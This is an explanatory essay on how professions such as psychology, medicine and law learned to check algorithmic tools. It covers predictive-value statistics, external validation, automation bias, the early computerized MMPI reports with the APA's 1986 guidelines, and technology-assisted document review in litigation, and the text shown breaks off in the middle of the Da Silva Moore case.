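# How psychology, law, medicine and auditing learned, or failed to learn, to check algorithms

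## What a profession needs in order to check an algorithm

An algorithmic tool is software that turns data about a case into a score, a flag, a ranking or a written conclusion that a professional may rely on. Psychologists, lawyers, doctors and auditors have worked with such tools for decades, though few of them trained as programmers or statisticians. A company writes the software, often keeps its workings secret, and sells it to many customers. The professional who uses it signs the result and is responsible if it is wrong.

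The professions' own rules make fairly clear that practitioners answer for how they use an algorithm's output. *Standard 9* (2014), the assessment chapter of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, holds psychologists responsible for interpreting a test even when an automated service scored it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, took a similar position in April 2024 when it adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). That report, as quoted by Law360, states that a physician who fails to apply human judgment to any AI output violates a professional duty.

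Judging an algorithm's output is hard. If a program gives a patient a 30% risk of dying within a month, neither the patient's death nor survival shows that 30% was wrong. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in passing in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that nobody can observe an individual's probability, only whether the event happened. A tool's errors show up over hundreds or thousands of cases, but one practitioner sees few of those and may never hear how they ended.

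### Using a tool and testing it

People can use a tool competently, knowing when and how to rely on it, without being able to test it. A profession can teach competent use through courses and manuals. Testing a tool means measuring how often it is wrong, so that its maker's claims can be challenged. This requires a large set of cases with known answers, access to the software, enough statistics to compare its answers with the known ones, and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. A practitioner in a small office may have none of these.

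Professional rules mostly ask for competent use and assume that somebody else has done the testing. *Standard 9* tells psychologists to choose automated scoring services on evidence that the program is valid. This is sound advice if such evidence exists and the seller is not its only source. The Joint Committee on Testing Practices' *Code of Fair Testing Practices* (2025) likewise gives test developers and test users separate roles. This division fails when users cannot see what they are supposed to evaluate. NCME's *Testing Standards*, a page from the National Council on Measurement in Education, reports that the experts who revised the main American testing standards in 2014 identified a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. In Nesta's *Shadow of the smart machine*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed, as a reform, that doctors and lawyers should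 ideally be able to inspect the data that go into their software and restrict where it is used.

Accountants have a similar rule. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, the International Federation of Accountants' guidance on the profession's ethics code, describes a financial controller with an inquiring mind who asks how an AI system works and whether anyone has tested it for its purpose. The controller still depends on someone else for the answers. Peres Jorge (2026), a director of the board that writes the code, told a congress in May 2026 that the board's technology experts saw adoption moving faster than both governance and understanding.

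European law draws a similar line. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026), a "high-risk" system must come in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A person could do all of that with only the provider's word for the system's error rate. Lawmakers softened a separate article on staff training in 2026. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that firms must still support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee that each person reaches a given level.

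None of this is unreasonable in itself. Nobody expects a family doctor to run validation studies, and a division of labor works well enough if someone acting for the profession actually does the testing.

### Measuring how often a tool is wrong

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 cases, and 50 of them are true cases, such as patients who have the disease or documents that matter to the lawsuit. The tool flags 160 cases, of which 40 are true and 120 are false alarms. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. (Doctors say sensitivity; lawyers who search documents say *recall*.) Its *positive predictive value*, or *precision*, is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 40 out of 160, or 25%. Both figures are accurate, so a salesman may quote the 80% while a nurse who deals with the false alarms quotes the 25%.

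Plain accuracy is little help here. The tool classifies 870 of the 1,000 cases correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would manage 950.

The same software has a lower positive predictive value when true cases are rarer. Suppose it still finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags about 12.6% of false ones (120 of every 950). If only 10 cases in 1,000 are true, it finds 8 of them and raises about 125 false alarms, so its positive predictive value falls from 25% to 6%. A buyer who relied on the 25% in a brochure, measured where the disease was more common, would overestimate how many flagged cases are true.

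Many tools produce a score, and somebody then picks the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", sums up a tool's performance across all possible cut-offs. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn sick person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the invented tool gave only flags, and a tie counted as half a win, its AUC would be about 0.84, whether there were 50 true cases per thousand or 10. *Genetic Risk Scores and Missing Heritability in Ovarian Cancer* notes that AUC is insensitive to the balance between true and false cases. It is therefore useful for comparing tools but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

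Many clinicians can define these terms but cannot use them in a calculation. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, surveyed French-speaking medical students and doctors online. Of those who answered the question, 75.7% picked the right definition of positive predictive value. Only 102 of 681 (15%) could calculate one for a COVID-19 test. The right answer was 26%, but more than a third of respondents put it at about 90%, which was the test's sensitivity. More respondents got it right when the problem was worded in numbers of patients (72 of 343) than in percentages (30 of 338), but those with more training in mathematics or research did no better than the rest. The respondents were volunteers, and mostly students, so the 15% is an unreliable estimate for doctors in general, but the gap between recognizing the definition and calculating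 the value is too wide for the sample to explain.

### Validation

Validation means checking a tool's outputs against known right answers. It is external when the data, and usually the people, are not the maker's.

Riley and colleagues divide the testing of a prediction tool into five steps. The tester finds a suitable set of cases, runs the unaltered tool on them, compares the predictions with what happened, assesses whether acting on the predictions would be useful, and reports the findings. The cases have to resemble the ones on which people will use the tool. The inputs have to be available when the tool is used, so a model used before surgery to predict deaths cannot rely on measurements taken during the operation. For some machine-learning tools the tester also needs the maker's cooperation, because the model exists only as sealed software or on the maker's server.

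In their own example, they took a model built on 2,188 heart-attack patients, which estimates the risk of death within 30 days from eight predictors, and tested it on 38,642 other patients from the same trial. The model ranked patients by risk well, with an AUC of 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction. But it predicted too many deaths among patients to whom it gave a risk above 20%. Statisticians call the agreement between predicted and observed risk *calibration*, which AUC does not measure.

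Tools usually do worse outside the setting where they were developed. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their model on outside data, and that AUC often dropped by 0.05 to 0.1 in those tests. Differences in patients, laboratory ranges and record-keeping habits may all contribute. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, an October 2026 review, found that 136 of 169 studies reported no clearly identifiable test on independent or held-back data. One model in that review scored 0.93 on its developers' data and 0.85 elsewhere.

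Outsiders can also find faults in a tool that authorities endorse. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes an independent test of the Framingham risk score by Collins and Altman, conducted while Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence was recommending the score. They found that its risk estimates were systematically inaccurate and that using it at the treatment thresholds of the time had no net benefit.

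But a model that passes a test can become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of deaths after heart surgery, consistently overestimated mortality in patients from 2001 to 2011, and its calibration worsened over that period, according to *Developing clinical prediction models*. Not everyone agrees that journals should require an external test with every new model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls that requirement misinformed because it pushes researchers into small or unrepresentative tests that mislead. This objection doesn't weaken the case for good external validation.

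### Automation bias

People who know that a tool makes mistakes may still follow its wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, researchers first identified it in cockpit crews. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which the user never looks at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

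Bad advice can make experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers planted the errors in 12 of 40 images, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product gives it.

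The evidence on whether training helps people check algorithms is discouraging. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Doctors who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The training left considerable room for error. But because every group had ChatGPT and had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the loss of good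 advice, or whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Changing what doctors see when they make a decision worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 trained doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. The display gave doctors the result of a rough test without making them better at testing the recommendations themselves.

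### What a profession can do, and who enforces it

A profession that wants its members to handle tools better has a limited set of means.

| Means | What it does | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional guideline | Advises members | Nobody, unless a regulator, court or insurer takes it up |
| Licensing rule | Sets exams, continuing education or conduct as a condition of practice | The licensing board |
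| Specialist credential | Qualifies some people to examine tools on behalf of others | The body that issues it, and any regulator or client that insists on it |
| Accreditation of workplaces | Sets conditions for a hospital, laboratory or firm | The accrediting body, backed by whoever requires accreditation |
| Discipline | Punishes an individual after a complaint | The professional association or the licensing board |
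| Liability | Makes a professional or firm pay for harm | Courts, when someone sues, and insurers through the terms of cover |

The same text can move from one row to another. The FSMB's report is nonbinding, as JD Supra points out, but the boards the federation represents can regulate doctors. According to CLEAR's *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care*, the report recommends compulsory continuing education on AI, which would become a licensing rule wherever a board adopted it. Psychology works similarly. Under APA's *2002 Ethics Code*, the association can expel a member, but expulsion doesn't take away the psychologist's license. State boards, government agencies and health insurers can impose their own sanctions for the same conduct, including on non-members.

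Nearly all of this applies to people rather than software. *FSMB recommendations for the ethical integration of AI in healthcare* states that state medical boards hold physicians accountable for how they use AI but do not regulate the tools. A typical licensing rule, in the Washington Administrative Code's *Assessment procedures*, bars psychologists from relying exclusively on automated test results. A psychologist can obey it by considering other evidence as well, and still not know whether the program is wrong about one patient in fifty or one in three. Liability gives professionals a reason to find out, but not the data they need to do so. Specialist credentials and workplace accreditation look more promising in principle, since a specialist can learn the statistics and a hospital holds the records of thousands of patients, but either can become a formality.

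### The test, and the choice of cases

The test of each reform is therefore whether members of the profession, or someone acting for them, could afterwards detect a bad tool, and whether they did. That person may be a hospital's statistician, an academic, a regulator or a hired specialist. The best evidence is a measured error rate, an experiment with planted errors, or a documented case of a professional catching a fault. Surveys in which professionals report feeling well prepared are much weaker evidence, because people can be confident and wrong. In Lakhlifi and colleagues' calculation task, median confidence was 80 out of 100, although only 15% of participants got the right answer.

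Nine cases follow: computer-written reports on psychological tests, software that searches documents for litigation, software evidence in court, lawyers' duty to understand technology now that AI tools invent citations, a hospital warning system for sepsis, computer-aided mammography, the audit of computerized accounts, New York City's audits of hiring software, and the new legal role of auditor to the companies that train the most capable AI models. The cases are hand-picked. In each, people without a computing background had to decide how far to trust software, or the law created an outside examiner to help them decide, and the response is documented.

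That last condition skews the set toward cases that led to lawsuits, scandals or published studies, because these leave records. A hospital that quietly tests a tool and decides not to buy it leaves almost no records, and so does a faulty tool that nobody catches. The nine cases can show how a check worked or failed, but the share that went well is not an estimate of how often professions succeed.

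## Psychology: computer-written test reports and the 1986 guidelines

Psychologists were probably better prepared to check an algorithm than lawyers, doctors or auditors. Measuring whether a test works is a branch of psychology, and clinical psychologists study it in graduate school. They also had research on whether a formula can do a clinician's job. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

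Two years later Meehl called for a "cookbook" of test interpretation, in which a psychologist could look up a pattern of scores and find what researchers had observed in people with that pattern. By the mid-1960s companies were selling computer programs that looked like such a cookbook, but most had a weaker basis than the research Meehl had in mind.

### From test answers to a written report

Most of the programs interpreted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 566 statements that a person marks true or false. The program first counts the relevant answers for each scale. Ten clinical scales cover traits such as depression, paranoia and social introversion, while a few "validity" scales detect people who answer dishonestly, defensively or at random. The program then converts each count into a *T-score*, scaled so that a reference group averages 50 with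 a standard deviation of 10. Clinicians commonly treat 70 as the threshold for a possible disorder. *The Validity of Computer-Based Test Interpretations of the MMPI*, Eyde, Kowal and Fishburne's chapter in Conoley, Gutkin and Wise's *The Computer and the Decision-Making Process* (1991), reports that the usual reference group was still a sample of white Midwestern adults tested before the Second World War.

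The program then matches the scores to stored sentences. The first such system, built at the Mayo Clinic, had a library of 62 statements, most of them triggered by a high score on a single scale. Later libraries were far larger. *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations* (Moreland, 1991), a review of the field, cites the developer of one commercial program, the Caldwell Report, as saying that it held more than 30,000 sentences. The rules also became more complex. One program printed that a client "may keep problems to himself too much" only if two validity scales were higher than a third, four clinical scales were below 65, and at least one of several other conditions was met.

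Those rules can come from data. To build a program for the Personality Inventory for Children, David Lachar collected descriptions of 431 children from parents, teachers and clinicians, and checked which descriptions went with which scores. About 28% of children who scored below 80 on the delinquency scale disliked school, compared with 70% of those who scored above 120. Lachar set the program to print "dislikes school" for scores above 89. Of the children who scored above 89, 57% disliked school, compared with 39% of all the children. That 57% is the sentence's positive predictive value, as described in the previous section, and a buyer could look it up.

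Moreland knew of only two commercial systems built this way. When researchers applied the published MMPI cookbooks strictly, most patients fitted none of the categories, and the descriptions were less accurate outside the clinics where they originated. So companies hired an expert to write the sentences and the rules, using clinical experience where there was no research. Raymond Fowler, who wrote the first widely used program, called this an "automated clinician", a stopgap "until the actuary comes". Meehl's finding in favor of statistics therefore gave these products little support, because the computer was applying a clinician's opinions.

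The rules could also make small differences in score look large. Moreland printed two reports from Lachar's own MMPI program for patients with high depression scores and otherwise similar profiles. A patient with a hysteria score above 69 was described as having little real motivation to seek help and a poor prognosis. For a patient at 69 or below, response to treatment was described as "often good". A patient who took the test again a week later could easily cross that line.

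### Matarazzo's charge and the reply

Fowler's program reached clinicians through a mail-in service that the drug company Roche set up in 1965. About a quarter of eligible American psychiatrists and psychologists used the service over 17 years. Cheap microcomputers then let almost anyone write and sell a competing program.

In 1983 Joseph Matarazzo, a clinical psychologist, argued in an editorial in *Science* that sellers should restrict these reports to qualified users until research showed that the reports' validity did not depend on the user's training. In *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations*, Matarazzo (1986) complained that the reports had yet to meet "even the most primitive scientific tests of validation". The article's subtitle called them "all mean and no sigma" because they described the average person with a given profile and ignored how much such people vary.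 One of his examples was a man whose answers showed that he rarely left home. The computer's report described him as reclusive and withdrawn, but he was in bed with a broken hip. Matarazzo also warned that legislators and courts would step in if psychologists failed to educate their members and do the research.

Richard Lanyon had made a related point in 1984, in a review that Moreland quotes. He feared that bad services would drive out the few good ones because professional buyers were "generally unable to discriminate among them". His claim is striking because psychology teaches its students about test validity.

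Fowler and James Butcher, who had each written a commercial MMPI program, answered Matarazzo in a critique titled "All Sigma and No Meaning". In 1969 Fowler had argued for such programs on the grounds that the psychologist who writes the rules usually knows the test better than the average user does, and that a computer can hold more research than a person remembers and retrieve it more reliably. Moreland accepted much of this argument but conceded that its first assumption had become weaker once anyone with a microcomputer could go into the business.

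Matarazzo and the defenders were partly arguing about different comparisons. An expert's program may well beat a mediocre clinician, and Moreland cites evidence that clinicians' readings of the MMPI had low validity. But a buyer would still not know how often a particular program was wrong.

### What the validity studies found

Moreland's review is the fullest account of the early research. He worked for National Computer Systems, which sold MMPI reports, but he sharply criticized studies that made the industry look good.

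Some researchers asked one group of raters to describe a patient from the computer report alone, then compared their descriptions with one from someone who knew the patient or the case file. Agreement was modest, with an average correlation of 0.22 in Anderson's 1969 study of 28 patients and 0.36 in Moreland's own study of 70 profiles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hedlund and colleagues checked the Mayo program against the records of 100 patients in a military hospital and found a false-positive rate of 62%. These figures probably understate the programs' accuracy, because hospital records often omit symptoms and the rating scales covered only a small part of what the reports contained.

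A simpler approach was to send clinicians a report on one of their own patients and ask whether it was accurate. Most said it was. But a statement that someone doubts herself at times and finds it hard to trust others would fit almost any psychiatric patient, and most other people. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such statements as personal insights the *Barnum effect*. Butcher compared these studies to a policeman showing a witness a single photograph and asking whether this is the culprit, instead of arranging a lineup.

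The largest of them, Lachar's study of 1,410 patients, had a further flaw, because Lachar told raters to mark a paragraph as accurate if they had no information about it. Good prose may also have raised ratings. In a 1974 dissertation, Chase found that clinicians rated the Roche and Caldwell reports well and those from a company called Behaviordyne poorly, and complained about Behaviordyne's English. When Chase compared the same reports with independent descriptions of the patients, Behaviordyne's matched best. The study covered only three MMPI profiles, which is too few to rank the products, but it does cast doubt on customer satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

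Moreland and Onstad finally ran a blind comparison, in which seven psychologists and a psychiatrist rated 86 pairs of reports from Butcher's program, the Minnesota Report. One report in each pair came from the patient's own test and the other from a similar profile that was not the patient's.

| Section of the report | Rated accurate, patient's own report | Rated accurate, other report | Difference in points |
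|---|---|---|---|
| Profile validity | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| Relations with other people | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Stability of behavior | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 23 |

The genuine reports scored higher in every section, so the program was conveying real information about the patients. But clinicians also accepted most sections of a report that belonged to someone else. Some of that was legitimate, since similar profiles should produce some of the same sentences. The sections on profile validity and stability both scored 90% in the genuine reports, so they would have most impressed a clinician who saw only those reports, yet they distinguished patients least.

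One clinician's opinion is also an unreliable measure. Eyde and colleagues asked experienced clinical psychologists to rate individual sentences produced by seven commercial programs against the case histories of patients at an army hospital. According to Moreland, the average reliability of a pair of raters ranged from 0.16 to 0.49 depending on the case, and rose to between 0.70 and 0.92 only when the researchers pooled all the raters. Testing these programs therefore required a panel of raters, which few practicing psychologists had.

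Butcher, Perry and Atlis reviewed the later research in 2000 and concluded that computer reports were a valuable addition to clinical judgment but could not replace it. Matarazzo had called for much the same approach in 1986, so by 2000 the two sides roughly agreed on how to use the reports.

### The 1986 guidelines

The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted interim standards on automated interpretation in 1966. In the early 1980s its office was getting several calls a week from members with questions or complaints about computerized testing, and in 1984 its board told two committees to write fuller guidelines. Conoley and colleagues reprint the result, *Guidelines for Computer-Based Tests and Interpretations* (1986), with a commentary by Bert Green, who worked on the final version.

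The first nine of the 31 guidelines are for users. Eight of those concern giving the test: a quiet room, a legible screen, working equipment, help for people unused to keyboards. The ninth deals with the written report, which psychologists should use only together with their professional judgment. According to the comment beneath it, however, a well-designed statistical system will usually beat a professional who has the same information, so users should alter a report only for good and compelling reasons. Green admitted that the guidelines "come down firmly on both sides of the issue". A psychologist who knew about the broken hip had a good reason to overrule the computer, but merely doubting a paragraph was little reason to change it.

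The other 22 guidelines are for developers, and they are much more demanding. Developers should:

- check their scoring and interpretation, since nobody can assume that these are accurate (guideline 20);
- publish a manual with the reasoning and evidence behind the interpretations (21), and explain there or in the report how the program gets from scores to statements (25);
- tell users how consistently the program would classify the same person (23);
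- separate statements based on research from those based on an expert's opinion (27), and give users the means to judge that expert (28);
- show, for predictions based on research, how often people in each category actually behaved as predicted (29).

Guideline 29 comes close to recommending a positive predictive value for every such prediction. A company that followed all the guidelines would have given its customers most of the information they needed to challenge it, but they would still have had to trust the company's own data.

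Under Guideline 31, outside reviewers should get "adequate information" and "reasonable access" to the system, if necessary under a promise of secrecy. An early draft would have let them see all of it. Green reports that publishers refused to accept this and that the final wording came from their counterproposals. He thought little was lost, because few reviewers could work out from source code how a program would behave. He thought they would learn more by entering sets of answers, changing a few answers to see what difference it made, and running the same sets through several companies' programs. This is a sensible way to find a program that is unstable or out of line with its rivals, but it can't show whether a report is true of the patient. Checking that requires patients about whom the facts are already known.

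The association could not make companies comply. The guidelines bind only its members, and according to the text, corporations, which are not members, sell most of the products. At most, a psychologist who worked for one of these companies might have had to answer to an ethics committee.

In 1987 a federal court held that copyright covered the MMPI's scoring data as well as its questions. It ordered Applied Innovations, a small company that sold MMPI scoring software, to pay National Computer Systems more than $225,000. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the ruling in 1989. In Conoley and colleagues' volume, Bersoff and Hofer found the reasoning on scoring data unpersuasive but advised anyone planning a system based on published norms to see a lawyer first. They also noted that scoring rules are easier to hide in a computer program than in a printed key.

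Some sellers disclosed more than they had to. Lachar published all the rules and statements of his MMPI program in 1974, and National Computer Systems later gave a reviewer the algorithms of one of its personnel reports. But Eyde and her co-authors describe these as exceptions and note that many companies did not even supply a user's guide.

After the guidelines appeared, buyers still had little scientific data to help them choose a program, to judge by research on the revised test, the MMPI-2. When *Relative User Ratings Of MMPI-2 Computer-Based Test Interpretations* was published, eight interpretation programs were on sale and researchers had evaluated few of them. *Diagnostic Reliability Of MMPI-2 Computer-Based Test Interpretations* points out that different programs can suggest widely different diagnoses for an identical profile, in which case at least some of them must be wrong. Deskovitz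 and Weed, in *Interpretive Reliability Of Six Computer-Based Test Interpretation Programs*, have since measured agreement between programs across 20 common types of profile, which is close to the comparison that Green proposed.

### Restricting buyers and reviewing tests

Psychology had two other means of control, both older than the computer reports. Test publishers sort their products into levels and sell the sensitive ones only to people with the right qualifications. Pearson's British store lists an MMPI-2 interpretive report at £49.14 before tax and restricts it to Level C, the highest level. Such restrictions partly address Matarazzo's worry about unqualified users. An APA task force issued further advice on user qualifications in 2000. But restricting sales does nothing about unvalidated reports, since a qualified buyer sees the same finished text as anyone else.

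Some psychologists also criticize how qualified colleagues use tests. In *Ethical issues in the use of computerized assessment*, Schulenberg and Yutrzenka (2004) treat clinicians' misuse of computer reports as well documented. They cite two critics who argued in 1998 that most interpretation software was unfit for use, partly because it encouraged people to use tests they did not fully understand. In surveys of European psychologists from 2000 and 2009, described in *Test Usage and Quality Awareness among Norwegian Psychologists* (2025), respondents wanted more regulation by professional or government bodies, and many thought that both the tests and their colleagues' use of them were inadequate.

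Independent reviewers came closer to being able to test the programs. The Buros institute in Nebraska publishes the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, in which experts with no stake in a test assess its evidence, and guideline 31 names the institute as one of the bodies to which developers should give access. Its reviewers began assessing computer reports early. Butcher's remark about the policeman comes from a Buros review, as does Eyde's assessment of how far one program's statements rested on research and how far on its author's judgment. Eyde had the company's algorithms to work from. Few other professions had anything like this. But the reviewers could not compel disclosure, and many compared several programs on a single patient, which Moreland found informative but too unscientific to count as validation.

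### Guidance on AI tools

In June 2025 the APA issued *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology*. It asks psychologists to tell clients when they use AI and get their consent, to protect clients' data, to watch for bias, and to review the output critically before relying on it. Final responsibility stays with the psychologist, as it did under the 1986 guidelines. State licensing rules add little on this point, though Washington's ban on relying exclusively on automated test results would presumably cover a report written by a language model.

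People who build and evaluate tests have more technical advice available. The guidelines described in SIOP's *New Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* include a chapter on technical quality that covers the validation of technology-based tests. *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* reports that the measurement profession has begun work on revising the joint testing standards of 2014. Neither is likely to lead a clinician in private practice to carry out a validation study.

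The clinician's position is in one way worse than it was in the 1980s. The old programs chose from a fixed library of sentences, so a researcher could in principle check each sentence and the rule that triggered it. A language model writes new text each time and may describe the same scores differently. Moreland and Onstad's lineup would still work, because it requires no access to the software. A group practice could have its AI tool write two reports for each patient, one from the patient's own scores and one from somebody else's, and see whether colleagues who know the patient can identify the right one. Neither the APA's guidance nor Washington's rule requires such a test.

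## Law: software that searches documents for litigation

During the *discovery* stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The party that holds the documents searches them, and its lawyer certifies that the response is based on a reasonable inquiry. The opponent sees only the documents it receives. A large company may hold millions of emails, too many to read, so its lawyers rely on software to find the relevant ones. Lawyers came closer than psychologists to testing their software themselves, but only after they learned how badly they could misjudge a search.

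### What the lawyers thought they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for unlimited further searches, and a request closed only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

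Blair and Maron then drew random samples from documents the searches had not retrieved, concentrating on parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. Across the 40 requests the researchers scored, average recall (the share of relevant documents found) was 20%. Precision averaged 79%, so about four in five of the documents the lawyers saw from their searches were relevant, which may explain their confidence. The 20% is an upper limit because the researchers did not count relevant documents in the parts of the collection they did not sample.

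Letting the lawyers run the searches themselves made no clear difference. On five requests, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The computer scientist Gerard Salton (1986) replied that broader queries, or the program's ranking feature, would have found more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. Even if so, a lawyer who believes a search has found 75% of the relevant documents has no reason to broaden it.

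### How technology-assisted review works

Keyword searching requires a lawyer to guess which words other people used. *Technology-assisted review*, also called predictive coding, learns from examples instead. A typical review has five steps:

1. Lawyers who know the case read a sample of documents and label each one relevant or not.
2. A classifier, a program that learns which features distinguish the two groups, gives every other document a score, say from 0 to 100.
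3. The lawyers read and label further batches, and the program updates its scores until they settle down.
4. The lawyers choose a cutoff. They review or hand over the documents above it and discard the rest.
5. They read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

In a newer version, called continuous active learning, the program repeatedly shows the lawyers the unread documents it ranks highest and learns from each judgment they make, so there is no separate training stage.

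In the fifth step, lawyers sample the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had no such estimate. Suppose a company has 3 million emails. Its lawyers choose a cutoff, read all 100,000 emails above it and find that 60,000 are relevant. They then draw 2,399 of the 2.9 million discarded emails at random and find that 24 are relevant.

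- The relevant share of the discards, which lawyers call *elusion*, is 24 ÷ 2,399, or 1.0%.
- The estimated number of missed emails is 1.0% of 2.9 million, or about 29,000.
- Estimated recall is 60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 29,000), or 67%.

An elusion rate of 1% sounds excellent, but here it means that the review missed a third of the relevant emails.

A different random sample might have contained a few more or fewer relevant emails. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.64% to 1.49%, which corresponds to between 19,000 and 43,000 missed emails and recall between 58% and 76%. Halving that range would take a sample about four times as large. A vendor could truthfully describe a random sample of 2,399 as accurate to within two percentage points, but two percentage points of 2.9 million emails is 58,000, almost as many as the lawyers found.

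The estimate also depends on the lawyers' labels. If the lawyers overlooked half of the relevant emails in the discard sample, true recall would be about 51%. People do make such mistakes. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reanalyzed a study in which two professional teams had read the same 5,000 documents. Both teams marked only 28% of the documents that at least one team marked relevant.

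### The TREC experiments

Maura Grossman was a litigator in New York, and Gordon Cormack was a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their main data came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public experiments run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC added a Legal Track in 2006.

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a mock lawsuit in which eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For each of seven document requests, a senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant, and each team could question that lawyer for up to ten hours. The organizers then drew a sample that included emails no team had submitted. Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers labeled the sample, and teams could appeal any label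 to the senior lawyer.

The appeals exposed many human errors. Every team that appealed won at least 70% of its appeals on each request. One reviewer marked 64% of a batch relevant when colleagues on the same request averaged 9%, and the organizers threw the batch out. The software-assisted teams also had uneven results. Only 5 of their 24 submissions reached 70% recall, and the organizers considered the scores for one request unreliable. Even good scores had wide margins of error. Waterloo's 78% recall on one request, for example, had a confidence interval from 48% to 100%.

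Grossman and Cormack asked whether such methods could do better than people who read everything. They compared five submissions, four from Waterloo and one from the company H5, with the human reviewers' original labels, using the labels after appeal as the right answers.

| Request | Human reviewers | Recall: assisted / manual | Precision: assisted / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Mainly law students | 78% / 76% | 91% / 5% |
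| Deals under one accounting rule | Mainly law students | 67% / 80% | 88% / 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 87% / 25% | 69% / 13% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76% / 37% | 84% / 26% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76% / 79% | 91% / 89% |
| Average | | 77% / 59% | 85% / 32% |

The assisted teams had much better precision and read, on average, 1.9% of the collection. Their average recall was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and came mostly from two requests on which professional reviewers did badly. Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professionals had missed on two requests, and judged that the relevance of only 4% was debatable. One of the missed documents was an email asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues, which a reviewer had marked irrelevant to the football request.

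Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because they thought those two were the most likely to beat manual review. The comparison therefore shows what the best methods could do, and a buyer cannot infer from it that a given vendor's product is good. Both had also been involved in the contest. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo submissions, and Grossman was the senior lawyer who defined relevance for the one request that H5 answered. The contest rules provided for Grossman's role, and other researchers could apply for the raw results.

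Estimating recall during a review remained difficult. *Overview of the TREC 2011 Legal Track* (Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, 2011) reports on a later round with 685,592 documents. According to an extract in e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), it concluded that several teams' recall was about as high as anyone could measure, but that the tools for estimating recall during a review needed to become more accurate. Lawyers in a real lawsuit never get an answer key, so they have to use such an estimate to decide when to stop.

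### Who may choose the method

Many lawyers would not use the technology until a judge had approved it. Andrew Peck (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and there were about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted the software but disagreed about how MSL should use it.

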